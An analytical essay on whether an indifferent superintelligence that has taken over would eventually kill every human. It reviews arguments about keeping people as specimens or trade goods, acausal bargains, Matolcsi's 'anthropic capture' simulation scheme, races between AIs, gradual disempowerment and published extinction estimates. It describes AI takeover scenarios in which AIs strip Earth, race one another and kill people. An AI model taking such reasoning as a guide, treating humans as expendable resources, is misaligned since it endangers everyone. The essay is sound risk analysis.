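Cooperation between species lasts partly because neither can build a replacement for the other. The wolves, for example, cannot build anything that helps them catch rodents better than a herd of geladas does. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives the example of cows, which people keep because they do not yet know how to rearrange a cow's matter into something more useful. If people learn to grow good meat in laboratories, the number of cows may collapse. He expects an AI to take people apart once it can turn their atoms into a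 better trading partner, or into a machine that does the same work without needing anything in return.

An AI that avoided people could build around an inhabited island for a long time if the island were hard to reach or poor in metals. But the islanders would be safe only while they were overlooked, until the AI's industry needed the site or made it uninhabitable from a distance.

### Workers, specimens and records

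Even an indifferent AI would need human workers until it had enough robots. After that, being useful would keep people alive only if they served some purpose better than anything the AI could make.

People often suggest that an AI might value truth, beauty or simplicity, and keep humans because they produce it. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber has made this argument about simplicity, and Elon Musk's company xAI has made it about truth and curiosity. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a deliberately less flattering example, an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and human factories make many wheels, but the matter in a human body could form far more symmetrical objects, and an automated factory could make more wheels than people do.

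They then grant the optimist a stranger AI, whose idea of symmetry does rank human beings above everything else. That AI could still satisfy its preference better by cloning the most symmetrical person alive, breeding or engineering more symmetrical versions, and keeping them all in the smallest space that would do, than by leaving the present population alone. Egg producers had no substitute for hens, yet they kept them in crowded sheds and bred them to lay faster. Conditions improved for some hens because people who cared about hens pressed for change.

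This argument is convincing for goals such as truth or symmetry, where we can easily imagine a better source than people. It is less convincing for goals that refer specifically to humans. An AI that wanted to know what *Homo sapiens* would do over the next thousand years could hardly find out by studying something else. The Sentinelese might be unusually interesting to it because so few outside influences have reached them, and moving them would ruin the study. Of all the uses for people, long-term observation gives the best reason to leave an isolated group where it lives.

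The argument that an AI would keep people alive to study them still has two weaknesses. First, an AI that could simulate people accurately might learn more from a thousand simulated islands than from one real one, and it could rerun the same century with different weather. Second, once another year of observing people was worth less to the AI than the solar power it could collect in that year by taking their sunlight, it would have no further reason to leave them that sunlight.

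For many scientific purposes, a sample would be enough. A human genome has about 3 billion letters and, at two bits per letter, takes up about 750 megabytes, so the genomes of 150 islanders would fit on a large memory card. To preserve their languages and memories, the AI would need recordings, or brain scans far more detailed than anyone can make today, but it would need to make them only once.

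Similar doubts apply to the idea that an AI would keep people alive as a piece of history, since it could preserve remains or records instead. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in its origins might preserve human brains, or a digital file of how people's atoms had been arranged. It could occasionally run a copy of someone and then switch the copy off.

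Because killing the last humans is irreversible, an AI that did not yet know what it might need them for might keep some alive in case it found a use. It would have the strongest reason to wait while its scans of people were poor, because it could not tell which missing detail would later matter. But once it had good enough records, it could keep its options open without keeping the people. This caution might let a remote community survive a few extra years or decades, depending on how quickly scanning improved.

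### Buyers from elsewhere

An AI with no use for humans might still keep them to trade. If it sends probes across the universe, it may eventually meet other civilisations with resources. Some might trade those resources for humans out of sympathy, curiosity or a policy of rescuing species that lost control of their machines. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could then get more of them by trading humans.

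Soares has suggested that an AI might store human brain states and sell them to aliens. He and Yudkowsky now call something like this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after a superintelligence. The copies might wake in an alien zoo, and it would be debatable whether everyone had really died. The buyers might also want humans for purposes that no human would agree to.

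An AI that wanted to sell twenty-first-century humans to aliens would do better to store scans of them than to keep a population alive, because the sale would be so far in the future. David Matolcsi, who defends several of these hopes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), thinks the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were common enough to be nearer, some would already have reached Earth. Even if they and the AI set out towards each other today at almost the speed of light, they would not meet for about 50 million years. Our species is only about 300,000 years old, so by then a living population would have evolved into something else, while a scan would be unchanged.

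An AI might also worry that a stronger alien civilisation would punish a machine that had killed its makers, or refuse to deal with it. If so, a few files in storage might not satisfy the aliens, and the AI would have a reason to leave people alive and at home. But the aliens would have to care how the AI had treated a species they had never met, and they would need some way to find out. An AI with 50 million years to prepare could probably produce a convincing false history. Soares also doubts that many civilisations would boycott an otherwise useful partner on principle.

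### Bargains between agents who never meet

The remaining arguments depend on acausal trade, in which agents cooperate without ever being able to communicate, because each can work out how the other will decide.

Imagine two copies of the same program in sealed rooms. Each can press a button that costs it $1 and gives the other copy $10. Neither will learn what the other did. A program that counts only the effects of its own press will keep the dollar, since pressing cannot bring it anything. But the copies run the same code on the same inputs, so they will make the same choice. Each gains $9 if both press and nothing if neither does. A program that takes this into account will press, even if its only goal is to make money for itself.

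The other party need not be an exact copy, but its choice must depend, through its reasoning, on what you would do. If the second room contained a machine built to press no matter what, the program would collect $10 from it and give nothing back.

Christiano thinks arguments of this kind are quite strong when sparing humans would take only a very small share of an AI's resources, because people would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. If humanity succeeded in building an AI that shared its values, humanity could use some of its resources to reward AIs elsewhere, or in simulations, that had spared their own humans. He also mentions a broader version, evidential cooperation in large worlds. Suppose the universe holds a huge number of civilisations and AIs that reason alike. An AI that decides to give a little weight to what others value then has evidence that many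 others are deciding the same, and some of them may be doing things it values.

Soares told Christiano that this broader version seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. He had already written at length against the idea that clever decision theory would make an AI generous. He argues that an AI that understood acausal trade would cooperate whenever that served its goals and would otherwise take everything, just as the program takes $10 from the machine that always presses. He does not claim that acausal trade is impossible.

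On this view, people who build a superintelligence by mistake are like that machine. They switch the AI on without being able to tell whether it will later be merciful, so its mercy could not have persuaded them to do it. To make a real bargain, they would have to understand the AI well enough to release it only if it would keep its side, and to recognize an AI that merely looked honest. Soares thinks anyone who could do this would know enough to build an AI that was good to people instead.

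He is persuasive about bargains with the humans who lost control. Christiano's proposal relies on a different set of humans, who kept it.

### An AI that might be in a simulation

Matolcsi turns that proposal into a concrete plan. He traces the basic idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007, and it appears in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". The plan has four steps:

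1. Humanity, or a similar species, builds an AI that shares its values, and goes on to control a large part of the universe.
2. It uses a little of this wealth to run many realistic simulations of societies that are about to build a superintelligence.
3. In some of them, an unfriendly AI takes over. If it alters itself so that it can never harm the people on its simulated Earth, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets.
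4. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether its world is real before making that change, it gets a computer to live on at best.

An AI that takes over the real Earth would know that such simulations might exist and that it might be inside one. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible, and that sparing people means giving up one planet. Let *q* be the probability that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing people pays if

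10 × *q* > 1 × (1 − *q*)

which is true whenever *q* is more than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The AI never has to become fond of anyone. Matolcsi also wants it to make the change while it is still young, before it is clever enough to tell a real universe from a fake one. If it later becomes certain that its world is real, it will already have made itself unable to harm people.

#### Does the number of simulations matter?

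One critic objected that a victorious AI could also run simulations, in which young AIs that killed everyone were left undisturbed. If the AI was much more likely to win than humanity, it could run far more simulations than humanity could and keep *q* low.

Matolcsi answered that the simulations take few resources and that the rewards are the deciding factor. An AI that wants every planet for itself would be unwilling to outbid humans who will give ten planets to save one. He conceded that an AI that reasoned consistently would not care how many simulations there were, because a million rewards of ten planets would be worth as much to it as one reward of ten million planets. He would still run many, in case the first AI to take over was less consistent and considered only how likely it was to be in a simulation.

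Without the simulations, the plan becomes an exchange between worlds where humanity keeps control and worlds where it does not. Let *p* be the chance that humanity succeeds, and let *c* be the share of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing people. If the winner has about the same resources in both cases, and the AI values each additional planet equally, humanity must offer a share of at least

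*c* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

Matolcsi assumes that sparing people would delay the AI by no more than a year, and he puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million, counting regions that aliens might take first. At that price:

| Chance that humanity succeeds | Share of its resources it must offer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 |
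| 1 in 100 million | everything |

So the plan would be affordable even if success were very unlikely, but not if it were almost impossible.

#### How rare are the worlds that could pay?

Soares thinks the worlds that could offer a trade may be extraordinarily rare. He and Matolcsi both use the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Soares says a person who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance need not believe that it succeeds in 20 per cent of the branches that start from today. The problem may be so easy that nearly all of them succeed or so hard that nearly all fail, and the person doesn't know which. If success needed 75 quantum coin tosses to come up heads, the surviving branches could not secure a single star for the others even by trading away everything they had.

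Matolcsi found this hard to reconcile with Soares's own work on AI safety. Quantum accidents affect who falls ill in a given year and, over decades, who is born. If such accidents could hardly change humanity's chances, neither could one researcher's career, and there would be little reason to work on AI safety. Soares agreed that going back 50 years would very probably make enough difference, though he doubted that a few years would. The drawback of going further back is that the survivors would be more distantly related to us and would have many more lost worlds to care about.

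Soares and Matolcsi began to draw up a bet, with judges to decide who was right, but Soares withdrew one of his objections before they finished. He had thought the simulators would waste nearly all their payments on imaginary AIs that never took over anywhere, so a real AI could expect very little. Matolcsi pointed out that the simulators could wait until a real species in their territory was about to build an unfriendly AI, and deal with that AI. Soares accepted this, but said it made the plan much like a sale to local aliens, who would not need a simulation because they could buy the AI's makers from it for one star and give the makers another star to live on. He still expected most such buyers to act on strange wishes, though he conceded that the share who were keeping to a bargain might not be negligible.

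#### Who else might be paying?

Humanity's offer would have to compete with other offers. An AI that wanted staples might offer to make paperclips in its world if the paperclip maker in ours made staples. The paperclip maker might also imagine simulators who rewarded it for efficiency, or for building gold obelisks. Matolcsi thinks a successful humanity is one of the likelier simulators, since people who had just survived the invention of AI would have an obvious interest in simulating that period. That is reasonable, but nobody has data on who runs simulations or why.

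Some commenters suggested widening the pool of payers through a kind of mutual insurance. Any species that might lose control of its AI would have a reason to join, and the species that kept control would pay to rescue those that didn't. Soares thought the premiums would be high, because members would tend to fail for the same reasons. He also pointed out that distant members could run copies of the victims at home instead of paying an AI. Rescuing people this way would not keep anyone on Earth alive.

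The survivors might not keep their promise. Matolcsi has promised to contribute if he lives to see such a future, but one commenter compared this to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. A million years after the danger has passed, the survivors may not want to give up ten planets for a simulated stranger. But the AI doesn't need to be certain that they would. If it thought there was an even chance, the smallest offer it would accept would double, which makes little difference when the offer starts at a millionth.

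An AI could understand this argument and still ignore it. Many shrewd people would not give up a house because the world might be a simulation, and Matolcsi accepts that an AI might refuse to give up a planet for the same reason. The argument is most likely to persuade an AI that takes strange possibilities seriously and multiplies their probabilities by what is at stake. Nobody knows whether the first AI able to take over would think that way.

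#### What the payment would buy

Matolcsi would offer an AI ten planets for leaving humanity free on Earth, with a deduction for everyone it kills while taking over. He doubts that the deduction would stop an AI from using nuclear weapons on the United States if that helped it win, but he thinks the AI would have no reason to attack Papua New Guinea. So if the AI accepted the full offer, people in remote places would probably survive the takeover, and they could stay where they were afterwards.

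Isolated populations would be much worse off if the AI wanted Earth badly enough to turn down the full offer. Under Matolcsi's proposal, the AI would get two planets for leaving any human population permanently alive and free, and also two for killing everyone but keeping digital copies of them running and conscious. An AI choosing between these two options would get the same reward for copying the people of Tristan da Cunha as for leaving them on their island, but copying them would also let it use Earth's sunlight.

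## If some people survived at first, would their descendants survive for good?

A few thousand people in remote places might survive a takeover and the first decades of industrial growth. But the claim that an indifferent AI would *eventually* kill everyone also covers all their descendants. Whether those descendants survive depends more on how quickly the danger fades than on how bad it is at the start.

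### How small risks add up

A community with a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out each year has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is 0.999^10,000, or about 5 in 100,000. If the risk never changes, the chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero.

A falling risk can leave some chance of lasting for ever. If h(t) is the yearly risk at time t, the chance of surviving until time T is

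S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral adds up the annual risk over all future years. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and smoothly halves every century, the integral is 1.44, so the community's chance of surviving for ever is exp(−1.44), or about 24 per cent. It has this chance even though its first year is ten times as dangerous as any year in the first example.

| Risk in first year | How the risk changes | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting for ever |
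|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Stays the same | 37% | 5 in 100,000 | None |
| 1% | Halves every 1,000 years | 7 in 10,000 | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 1% | Halves every 100 years | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 1% | Halves every 10 years | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The survivors' descendants could still be certain to die out eventually even if the annual risk of extinction kept falling. If the risk is 1 per cent in year 100, 0.1 per cent in year 1,000 and 0.01 per cent in year 10,000, and continues in that pattern, a community alive in year 100 has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching year one million, and no chance of lasting for ever. The claim that everyone would eventually die therefore depends on the risk not falling too fast.

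These patterns also affect how reassuring it would be to have survived so far. If the risk halves every century, a community that has lasted 500 years has a 96 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the risk is constant, the community's prospects are no better than they were on the first day.

### How many people would it take?

Some dangers would threaten a small group even if the AI did nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who claims humans would go extinct has to explain why survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail. They also distinguish extinction from the loss of the ability to reproduce. For example, a group of twelve pensioners in a bunker would still be alive, but it would die out because they could not have children.

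Younger groups can die out through bad luck. Consider a simple model in which each woman has a random number of daughters who survive to adulthood, 1.1 on average. One woman's female line then has an 82 per cent chance of eventually ending. With ten women, the chance that every line ends is 14 per cent, and with 50 it is about 1 in 16,000. But in this model the group can grow without limit. On an island that can feed only 200 people, the group will eventually have a long enough run of bad luck to die out, though this could take a very long time.

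Disasters that hit everyone at once are more dangerous. In 1885 Tristan da Cunha, which had about 100 inhabitants, lost 15 men when their boat disappeared on its way to a passing ship. The community recovered, partly because it still had contact with the outside world.

Inbreeding works more slowly. Children of related parents are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. After *t* generations, a population keeps this fraction of its original genetic variety:

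(1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ

The effective population size, Nₑ, is usually well below the head count because some people have no children and others have many. At an effective size of 50, a population loses 1 per cent of its genetic variety per generation and 63 per cent over 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years. At 500, it loses less than 10 per cent in the same time. Ian Franklin proposed these two numbers in 1980 as rough minimums, 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep the ability to adapt. Richard Frankham and colleagues argued in 2014 that both should be doubled.

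A very small group can leave lasting descendants. In 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific with six Polynesian men and about a dozen women. The men killed each other until only a few were left, yet by 1856 the island had nearly 200 people, and their descendants are alive today. This doesn't show that a dozen couples are usually enough, because nobody writes about most of the groups that failed.

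Researchers planning hypothetical starship voyages have estimated how many people a population needs to survive for many generations. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi found in 2018 that 98 people could sustain a healthy crew for 6,300 years if strict rules governed who had children with whom. Cameron Smith, who allowed for disasters and freer choices, recommended about 40,000 people for a much shorter voyage. The estimates differ mostly because of these assumptions, and survivors of a takeover couldn't count on avoiding disasters or keeping to strict rules about reproduction.

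Small groups can also lose skills. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inughuit in north-western Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They relearned both about 40 years later from Inuit who arrived from Baffin Island. If an AI's industry had made that journey impossible, they might never have relearned these skills.

But a population can survive losing skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its population was probably only a few thousand. Joseph Henrich has argued that this was too few to keep up complicated crafts, which would explain why Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and eating fish with scales. Other researchers dispute his explanation. Either way, the Tasmanians lived there for thousands of years until British settlers arrived in 1803 and took their land. Violence and disease killed most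 of the population within a few decades, though the Tasmanians have descendants today.

A few thousand people with enough land and sea could last a very long time, and a few hundred might, as a few hundred mammoths did on Wrangel Island. Isolation alone isn't a reason to expect people to die out soon, but it would make them less able to recover from anything the AI did.

### When a few days matter

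A takeover might leave several AIs in power instead of one. Christiano thinks conflict among them is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. The AIs as a group would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days for people's sake, but an AI that waited while the others did not could lose a great deal.

If two equally strong AIs whose industries double every year both paused for five days to move people out of the way, they would jointly lose about one part in 400 billion of the galaxies they could reach. If only one paused, its industry would fall 1 per cent behind the other's. That would still be a small loss as long as they grew peacefully, since it would end up with 49.8 per cent of their joint industry instead of half.

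War can turn this small gap into a large one. In Frederick Lanchester's simple 1916 model of combat, every unit can shoot at every enemy unit, so an army's strength grows with the square of its size. In this model, an army 1 per cent larger than an otherwise equal opponent can destroy it completely and still have 14 per cent of its own units left. Real wars are much less predictable, but an AI that expected one would not want to enter it even slightly weaker than its opponent.

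Space has a similar effect. If two probes fly to the same galaxy at the same speed, the one that leaves five days earlier arrives five days earlier. If the first to arrive can hold what it claims, the AI that launched later could lose every galaxy they both wanted.

Now suppose that both AIs care about people enough to value their survival as much as 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies, which is far more than slight care requires. They would get half the galaxies each if they set out together, but the first to set out alone would get 95 per cent, and its expansion would kill everyone. Each AI then faces these payoffs:

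| | Its rival waits | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 51 | 5 |
| It races | 95 | 50 |

Each AI does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, everyone dies, and each gets 50 when it could have had 51.

A wholly indifferent AI would place no value on saving people. Competition would still change its behaviour, because it would now lose something by leaving an inconvenient island until later. It might also fight over places it would otherwise have ignored, and its weapons could kill people neither side was targeting.

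Two AIs in this position would both gain from an agreement. If ten AIs each gave up the same share of their power to run shelters, none would fall behind the others. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that an industrial race would stop AIs that care slightly about people from saving them only if both the AIs could not coordinate and any AI that tried to save people would lose a substantial fraction of its resources. Superintelligences might coordinate far better than governments do, perhaps by inspecting each other's programs or jointly building a machine to enforce the deal. But each would have to be sure that the program it inspected was the one its rival was running.

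Competition between AIs might also be brief. Soares told Christiano that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If Soares is right, competition would add a lot of risk early on and very little later. It would threaten the survivors' distant descendants only if new rivals kept appearing, for example because an AI's copies turned against each other.

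### Successors with different goals

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an essay from October 2025, argues that new rivals would keep appearing. It assumes that AI improves gradually, the first superintelligences are fairly nice, defences stop most dangerous systems, and Earth becomes a protected zone. Its author considers these assumptions far too optimistic. The essay also assumes that nobody fully solves the problem of giving AIs the right goals and that no single group is in charge. The author guesses that most biological humans would still die out within 10 to 80 years, and considers even 80 years unrealistically long.

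Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, so there would soon be many kinds. Some would be "grabby", meaning they would try to claim as many resources as possible. At first there would be enough for everyone, but once all the matter in the solar system was claimed, the grabby minds would own more than the others, and their copies would tend to be grabby too. The early AIs might honour the agreement about Earth, but every later generation would have to honour it too. The author expects this to happen fast, since such minds could go through hundreds or thousands of years of thinking and change in one calendar year.

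The author illustrates this temptation with *Factorio*, a computer game about building factories on an alien planet. The author tried not to harm the native creatures, and spent a long time looking for a second oil field because the first lay under one of their colonies. Pollution from the mines still provoked attacks, and wiping out the nearest colony began to seem sensible. The author would not treat real people this way, but the example shows how a well-meaning player can face growing pressure to remove whoever is in the way.

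This is a serious argument, but evolution would remove some kinds of restraint faster than others. If AIs competed only on growth, one that gave up one part in 2.2 billion of its energy to leave Earth its sunlight would go through about 1.5 billion doublings before it fell to half the size of a rival that took everything. Natural selection against such a small handicap would be very weak. It would be much stronger early on, when a month's delay could matter, or if AIs that cared about people also tended to be more restrained in other ways.

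Growth inside the solar system would also run out too soon for a small grabby group to overtake everyone else easily. To catch up within the 44 doublings that lead to a full Dyson swarm, a group that began with a millionth of all industry would have to grow 2.7-fold each time the others doubled. After that, it would have to expand to other stars or take what others owned. One reader pointed out that if some region of space were impossible to conquer, or not worth the trouble, the people inside it would survive, though they would lose the rest of the universe.

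Other readers were more pessimistic. One compared us with *Homo erectus*, a clever species that lost out to cleverer relatives. The reader thought chimpanzees and gorillas survive in small numbers because they competed less directly with our ancestors and because we would be sad to lose them. The second reason wouldn't apply to an indifferent AI.

The author accepts that superintelligences might see the danger and agree on a permanent safeguard, but they would have to do it while those that still cared about such things were the strongest. A reader who preferred to handle problems as they arose replied that nobody watching a steam engine in 1712 could have planned for nuclear weapons and the internet. I think this is a good reason to distrust the range of 10 to 80 years, but it doesn't give us reason to expect that people would survive.

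### Losing ground without a war

People might also lose what they live on without anyone attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen even if no AI seized power. Economies and governments currently serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, workers earn about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AIs did the work, most of that income would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

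Governments could also stop depending on their citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies doesn't need an educated workforce, and one with automated police doesn't need officers who will follow orders. Countries funded mainly by oil already tend to depend less on their citizens. People could try to use the state to protect their incomes, but they would be relying on a government that no longer needed them.

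Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the world. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they rely on. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, but say much less about that step. Islanders who fish and grow potatoes could live without those supply chains, but they would need to keep their land.

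A legal owner can lose land too. Economists like taxes on the value of land because nobody can respond by producing less land. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, Ngo (2026) objects that these taxes take away people's ability to live independently. A self-sufficient group that uses little money owes little income tax, but a land tax forces it to earn enough every year to pay an amount based on what somebody else could do with its land.

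Ngo writes only briefly about advanced AI and does not apply this example to it, but in a world with advanced AI, a tax that treated everyone alike could take everything from farmers in a remote valley. A field that just feeds one person yields about 100 watts of food energy. Covered with Binder's solar film, it would yield 800 times as much energy, so a tax of 1 per cent of that potential output would be eight times the whole harvest.

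One of Ngo's readers replied that supporters of land taxes also want to share the revenue equally, so that everyone can afford an average plot. This would work if only humans received a share. If there were a million AIs for every human and they also received equal shares, the average plot would be far too small to live on. Other readers thought Ngo underrated economics, which has studied threats, trust and national identity for decades. They are probably right, but this doesn't solve the problem of farmers being unable to afford their land.

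In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes it worse but leave out the feedback that could stop it. He expects that people would notice what was happening, argue about it, organise and fight back. He says that in past technological changes, inventors made new things possible but societies decided whether to adopt them. This is a strong objection to the idea that people would lose power without resisting. It applies much less to the survivors of a completed takeover, because an AI could ignore their protests.

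The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they could not exist without us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a mathematical model in which families of AI systems compete and sometimes break down. Some AIs use part of their resources to help people, while others use everything to copy themselves. If people repair mainly the helpful ones, natural selection can favour helping. If people repair AIs too indiscriminately, or the AIs become good enough at repairing themselves, selection favours AIs that give no help at all.

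Even AIs that still help people somewhat may not help enough to keep the human population from shrinking. But in Lo and Zhao's model, AIs that cannot repair themselves never drive the human population to zero, because fewer people make fewer repairs and the AIs decline too. Lo and Zhao find that this protection depends on the AIs' need for people. An AI that held all power and ran its own factories would not need people, so the decline could continue until no one was left.

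### When would the danger fade?

A single AI without rivals would at least end the race. It would also have a reason to keep its goals unchanged, because an AI that wants to win at chess will win fewer games if it comes to prefer draughts. Copying errors need not be a problem. If it kept nine copies of its goals, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year, and repaired them every year by majority vote, the majority would go wrong about once in 80 million years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could keep a set of goals in force for millions of years or more. The AI would find it harder to decide what its old goals mean in a changed world than to store them.

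If an AI's goals stayed fixed, that would help survivors only if those goals left them somewhere to live. An AI that kept seeking more energy would eventually reach the last inhabited island. An AI with limited goals might finish building, do only routine maintenance and leave the island alone from then on, and the yearly risk to the people there could fall almost to zero. On Earth, this would require the AI to stop expanding well before it finished a Dyson swarm.

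If the AIs' goals changed from one generation to the next, people would face a new risk of extinction each time. If each new generation had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, people would have about an even chance of surviving 14 generations and a 1 per cent chance of surviving 90. Extinction would be permanent even if a later generation were kinder. But a kinder generation might arrive first and set up a permanent safeguard. If each generation were as likely to do that as to kill everyone, people would have an even chance of ending up safe for good. That outcome would depend on an AI that was no longer indifferent, so it would not refute the claim that an AI that stayed indifferent would eventually kill everyone.

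### Would the Sun count?

An AI might leave Earth alone, perhaps because it stopped growing or moved to other stars and never came back. The Sun would still threaten people's descendants, because it grows about 1 per cent brighter every 110 million years. In a billion years, that will warm Earth by roughly 7 °C before counting feedbacks, and extra water vapour could add much more warming. Kazumi Ozaki and Christopher Reinhard estimated in 2021 that Earth's air will stay rich in oxygen for only about another 1.1 billion years.

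Any descendants alive by then would probably have evolved into something else, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without anyone dying early. Descendants still on Earth would need a sunshade, a way to move the planet or somewhere else to live. In 2001 Don Korycansky, Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams calculated that steering a large asteroid past Earth about once every 6,000 years could slowly widen Earth's orbit and keep the planet cool. An indifferent superintelligence could presumably do this easily but would have no reason to.

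If the AI had only failed to help, it would be odd to say that it killed these people, because the Sun would have brightened anyway. Greenblatt's definition of extinction would not count their deaths either. The distinction may not matter to someone who cares only whether humanity lasts.

If the AI destroyed the survivors' rockets, or claimed every other planet before they could reach one, it would be partly responsible for their descendants' deaths even if it never touched Earth. Without the AI, humans might have settled other planets or learned to shade Earth from the sun. This applies less clearly to the Sentinelese, who have no rockets, though their descendants would have had a billion years to build some.

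## How likely have people judged extinction to be, and why do they differ?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone range from below 1 per cent to above 90 per cent. They differ partly because people are answering different questions. Some assume that AIs have already taken over and ask whether anyone would survive. Others allow for the chance that nobody builds an AI capable of taking over, or that people keep control of it, so their estimates are lower even if they agree about everything else.

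In 2023, Christiano guessed that there was a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 per cent chance that most humans would die because of one. That implies about a 50 per cent chance of mass death if a takeover happened. Counting other causes, such as a more destructive war, he put the overall chance that most humans would die within 10 years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20 per cent. None of these figures is an estimate of extinction, because a billion people could survive even if most humans died.

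### How Greenblatt gets to 25 per cent

Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research break the risk after a takeover into parts. He begins with industrial expansion:

1. He thinks it 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it.
2. He gives a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or racing each other. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 per cent, for a slight motive that works.
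3. He also sees a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 per cent to 15. The chance that industry kills a large share of people is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.85, or 28 per cent.
4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which brings the 28 per cent down to about 25.
5. He puts the chance that industry kills literally everyone at 15 per cent.

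He adds 4 per cent to this for AIs that actively want people dead and 5 per cent for extinction during the takeover itself, which makes 24 per cent, rounded to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects an average of 35 per cent of people to die, so about half of everyone alive dies "in expectation". This is an average over very different outcomes, not a prediction that half will die.

Greenblatt doesn't explain how he gets from 25 per cent in step 4 to 15 per cent in step 5. He accepts the conditional claim and puts the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare anyone at 15 per cent, so his figure for extinction may be the chance of that case. If so, AIs with a motive too slight to prevent mass killing would still leave some people alive. His optimism would then come almost entirely from expecting the AIs to have some motive.

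The result is therefore very sensitive to the first step. If *s* is the chance that industry leaves somebody alive, and the other two risks are independent of it, then

chance of extinction = 1 − 0.96 × 0.95 × *s*

The value of *s* depends on how likely a slight motive is, how often it fails, and whether anyone survives when it does:

| Chance of a slight motive | Failures still leave survivors | 20% fail and leave nobody | 50% fail and leave nobody |
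|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| 85% | 22% | 38% | 61% |
| 50% | 54% | 64% | 77% |
| 10% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Greenblatt's own estimate is closest to the 22 per cent in the second row. If slight motives failed as often as he first supposed and nobody survived the failures, the same inputs would give 38 per cent. But someone who thinks a slight motive is only 10 per cent likely gets an estimate above 90 per cent in every column, so the failure rate hardly changes their answer.

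One reader of the Redwood Research notes was close to that position. He agreed with the reasoning but could not put the chance that an AI would show humans even a little care above 10 to 15 per cent. He gave 1 per cent to preferences left over from training, because he thought that developers who had managed to make an AI care about people would probably have prevented the takeover as well. He gave another 1 per cent to bargains with humans in other branches of reality, and 5 to 10 per cent to trade with aliens.

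Greenblatt became a little less optimistic in the discussion under the Redwood Research notes. He raised his estimate of the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity from 25 per cent to perhaps 35 per cent, and put the chance of something like extinction at perhaps 25 per cent. If the extinction figure covers industry alone, as his earlier 15 per cent did, the total becomes about 32 per cent.

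He also estimated the two possible sources of the slight motive separately. He thought the AIs were 35 per cent likely to care enough for their own reasons, and 75 per cent likely to receive a good enough offer from someone else. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent, almost exactly his original figure. But he agreed that they are correlated, because a universe where minds easily become kind would have both kinder AIs and more outsiders willing to make such offers. The 75 per cent figure also depends on the AIs caring about these offers and on nobody making a better offer for some other outcome. Both points suggest that 84 per cent is too high.

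The critic he was answering would allow at most a 25 per cent chance for kindness and 50 per cent for trade, and personally believed both were much less likely. If the two are independent, even those upper limits would give a 43 per cent chance of extinction.

### Others who assume a takeover

Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die after a takeover, while Greenblatt expects half to die. Without assuming a takeover, Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent.

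He doesn't show how he gets 89 per cent from these figures. That figure follows if the 63 per cent are all cases without a takeover and the middle cases kill half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4) / 37 is 89 per cent. Those assumptions exclude takeovers in which almost nobody dies, so some of his disagreement with Greenblatt may be about which events count as takeovers.

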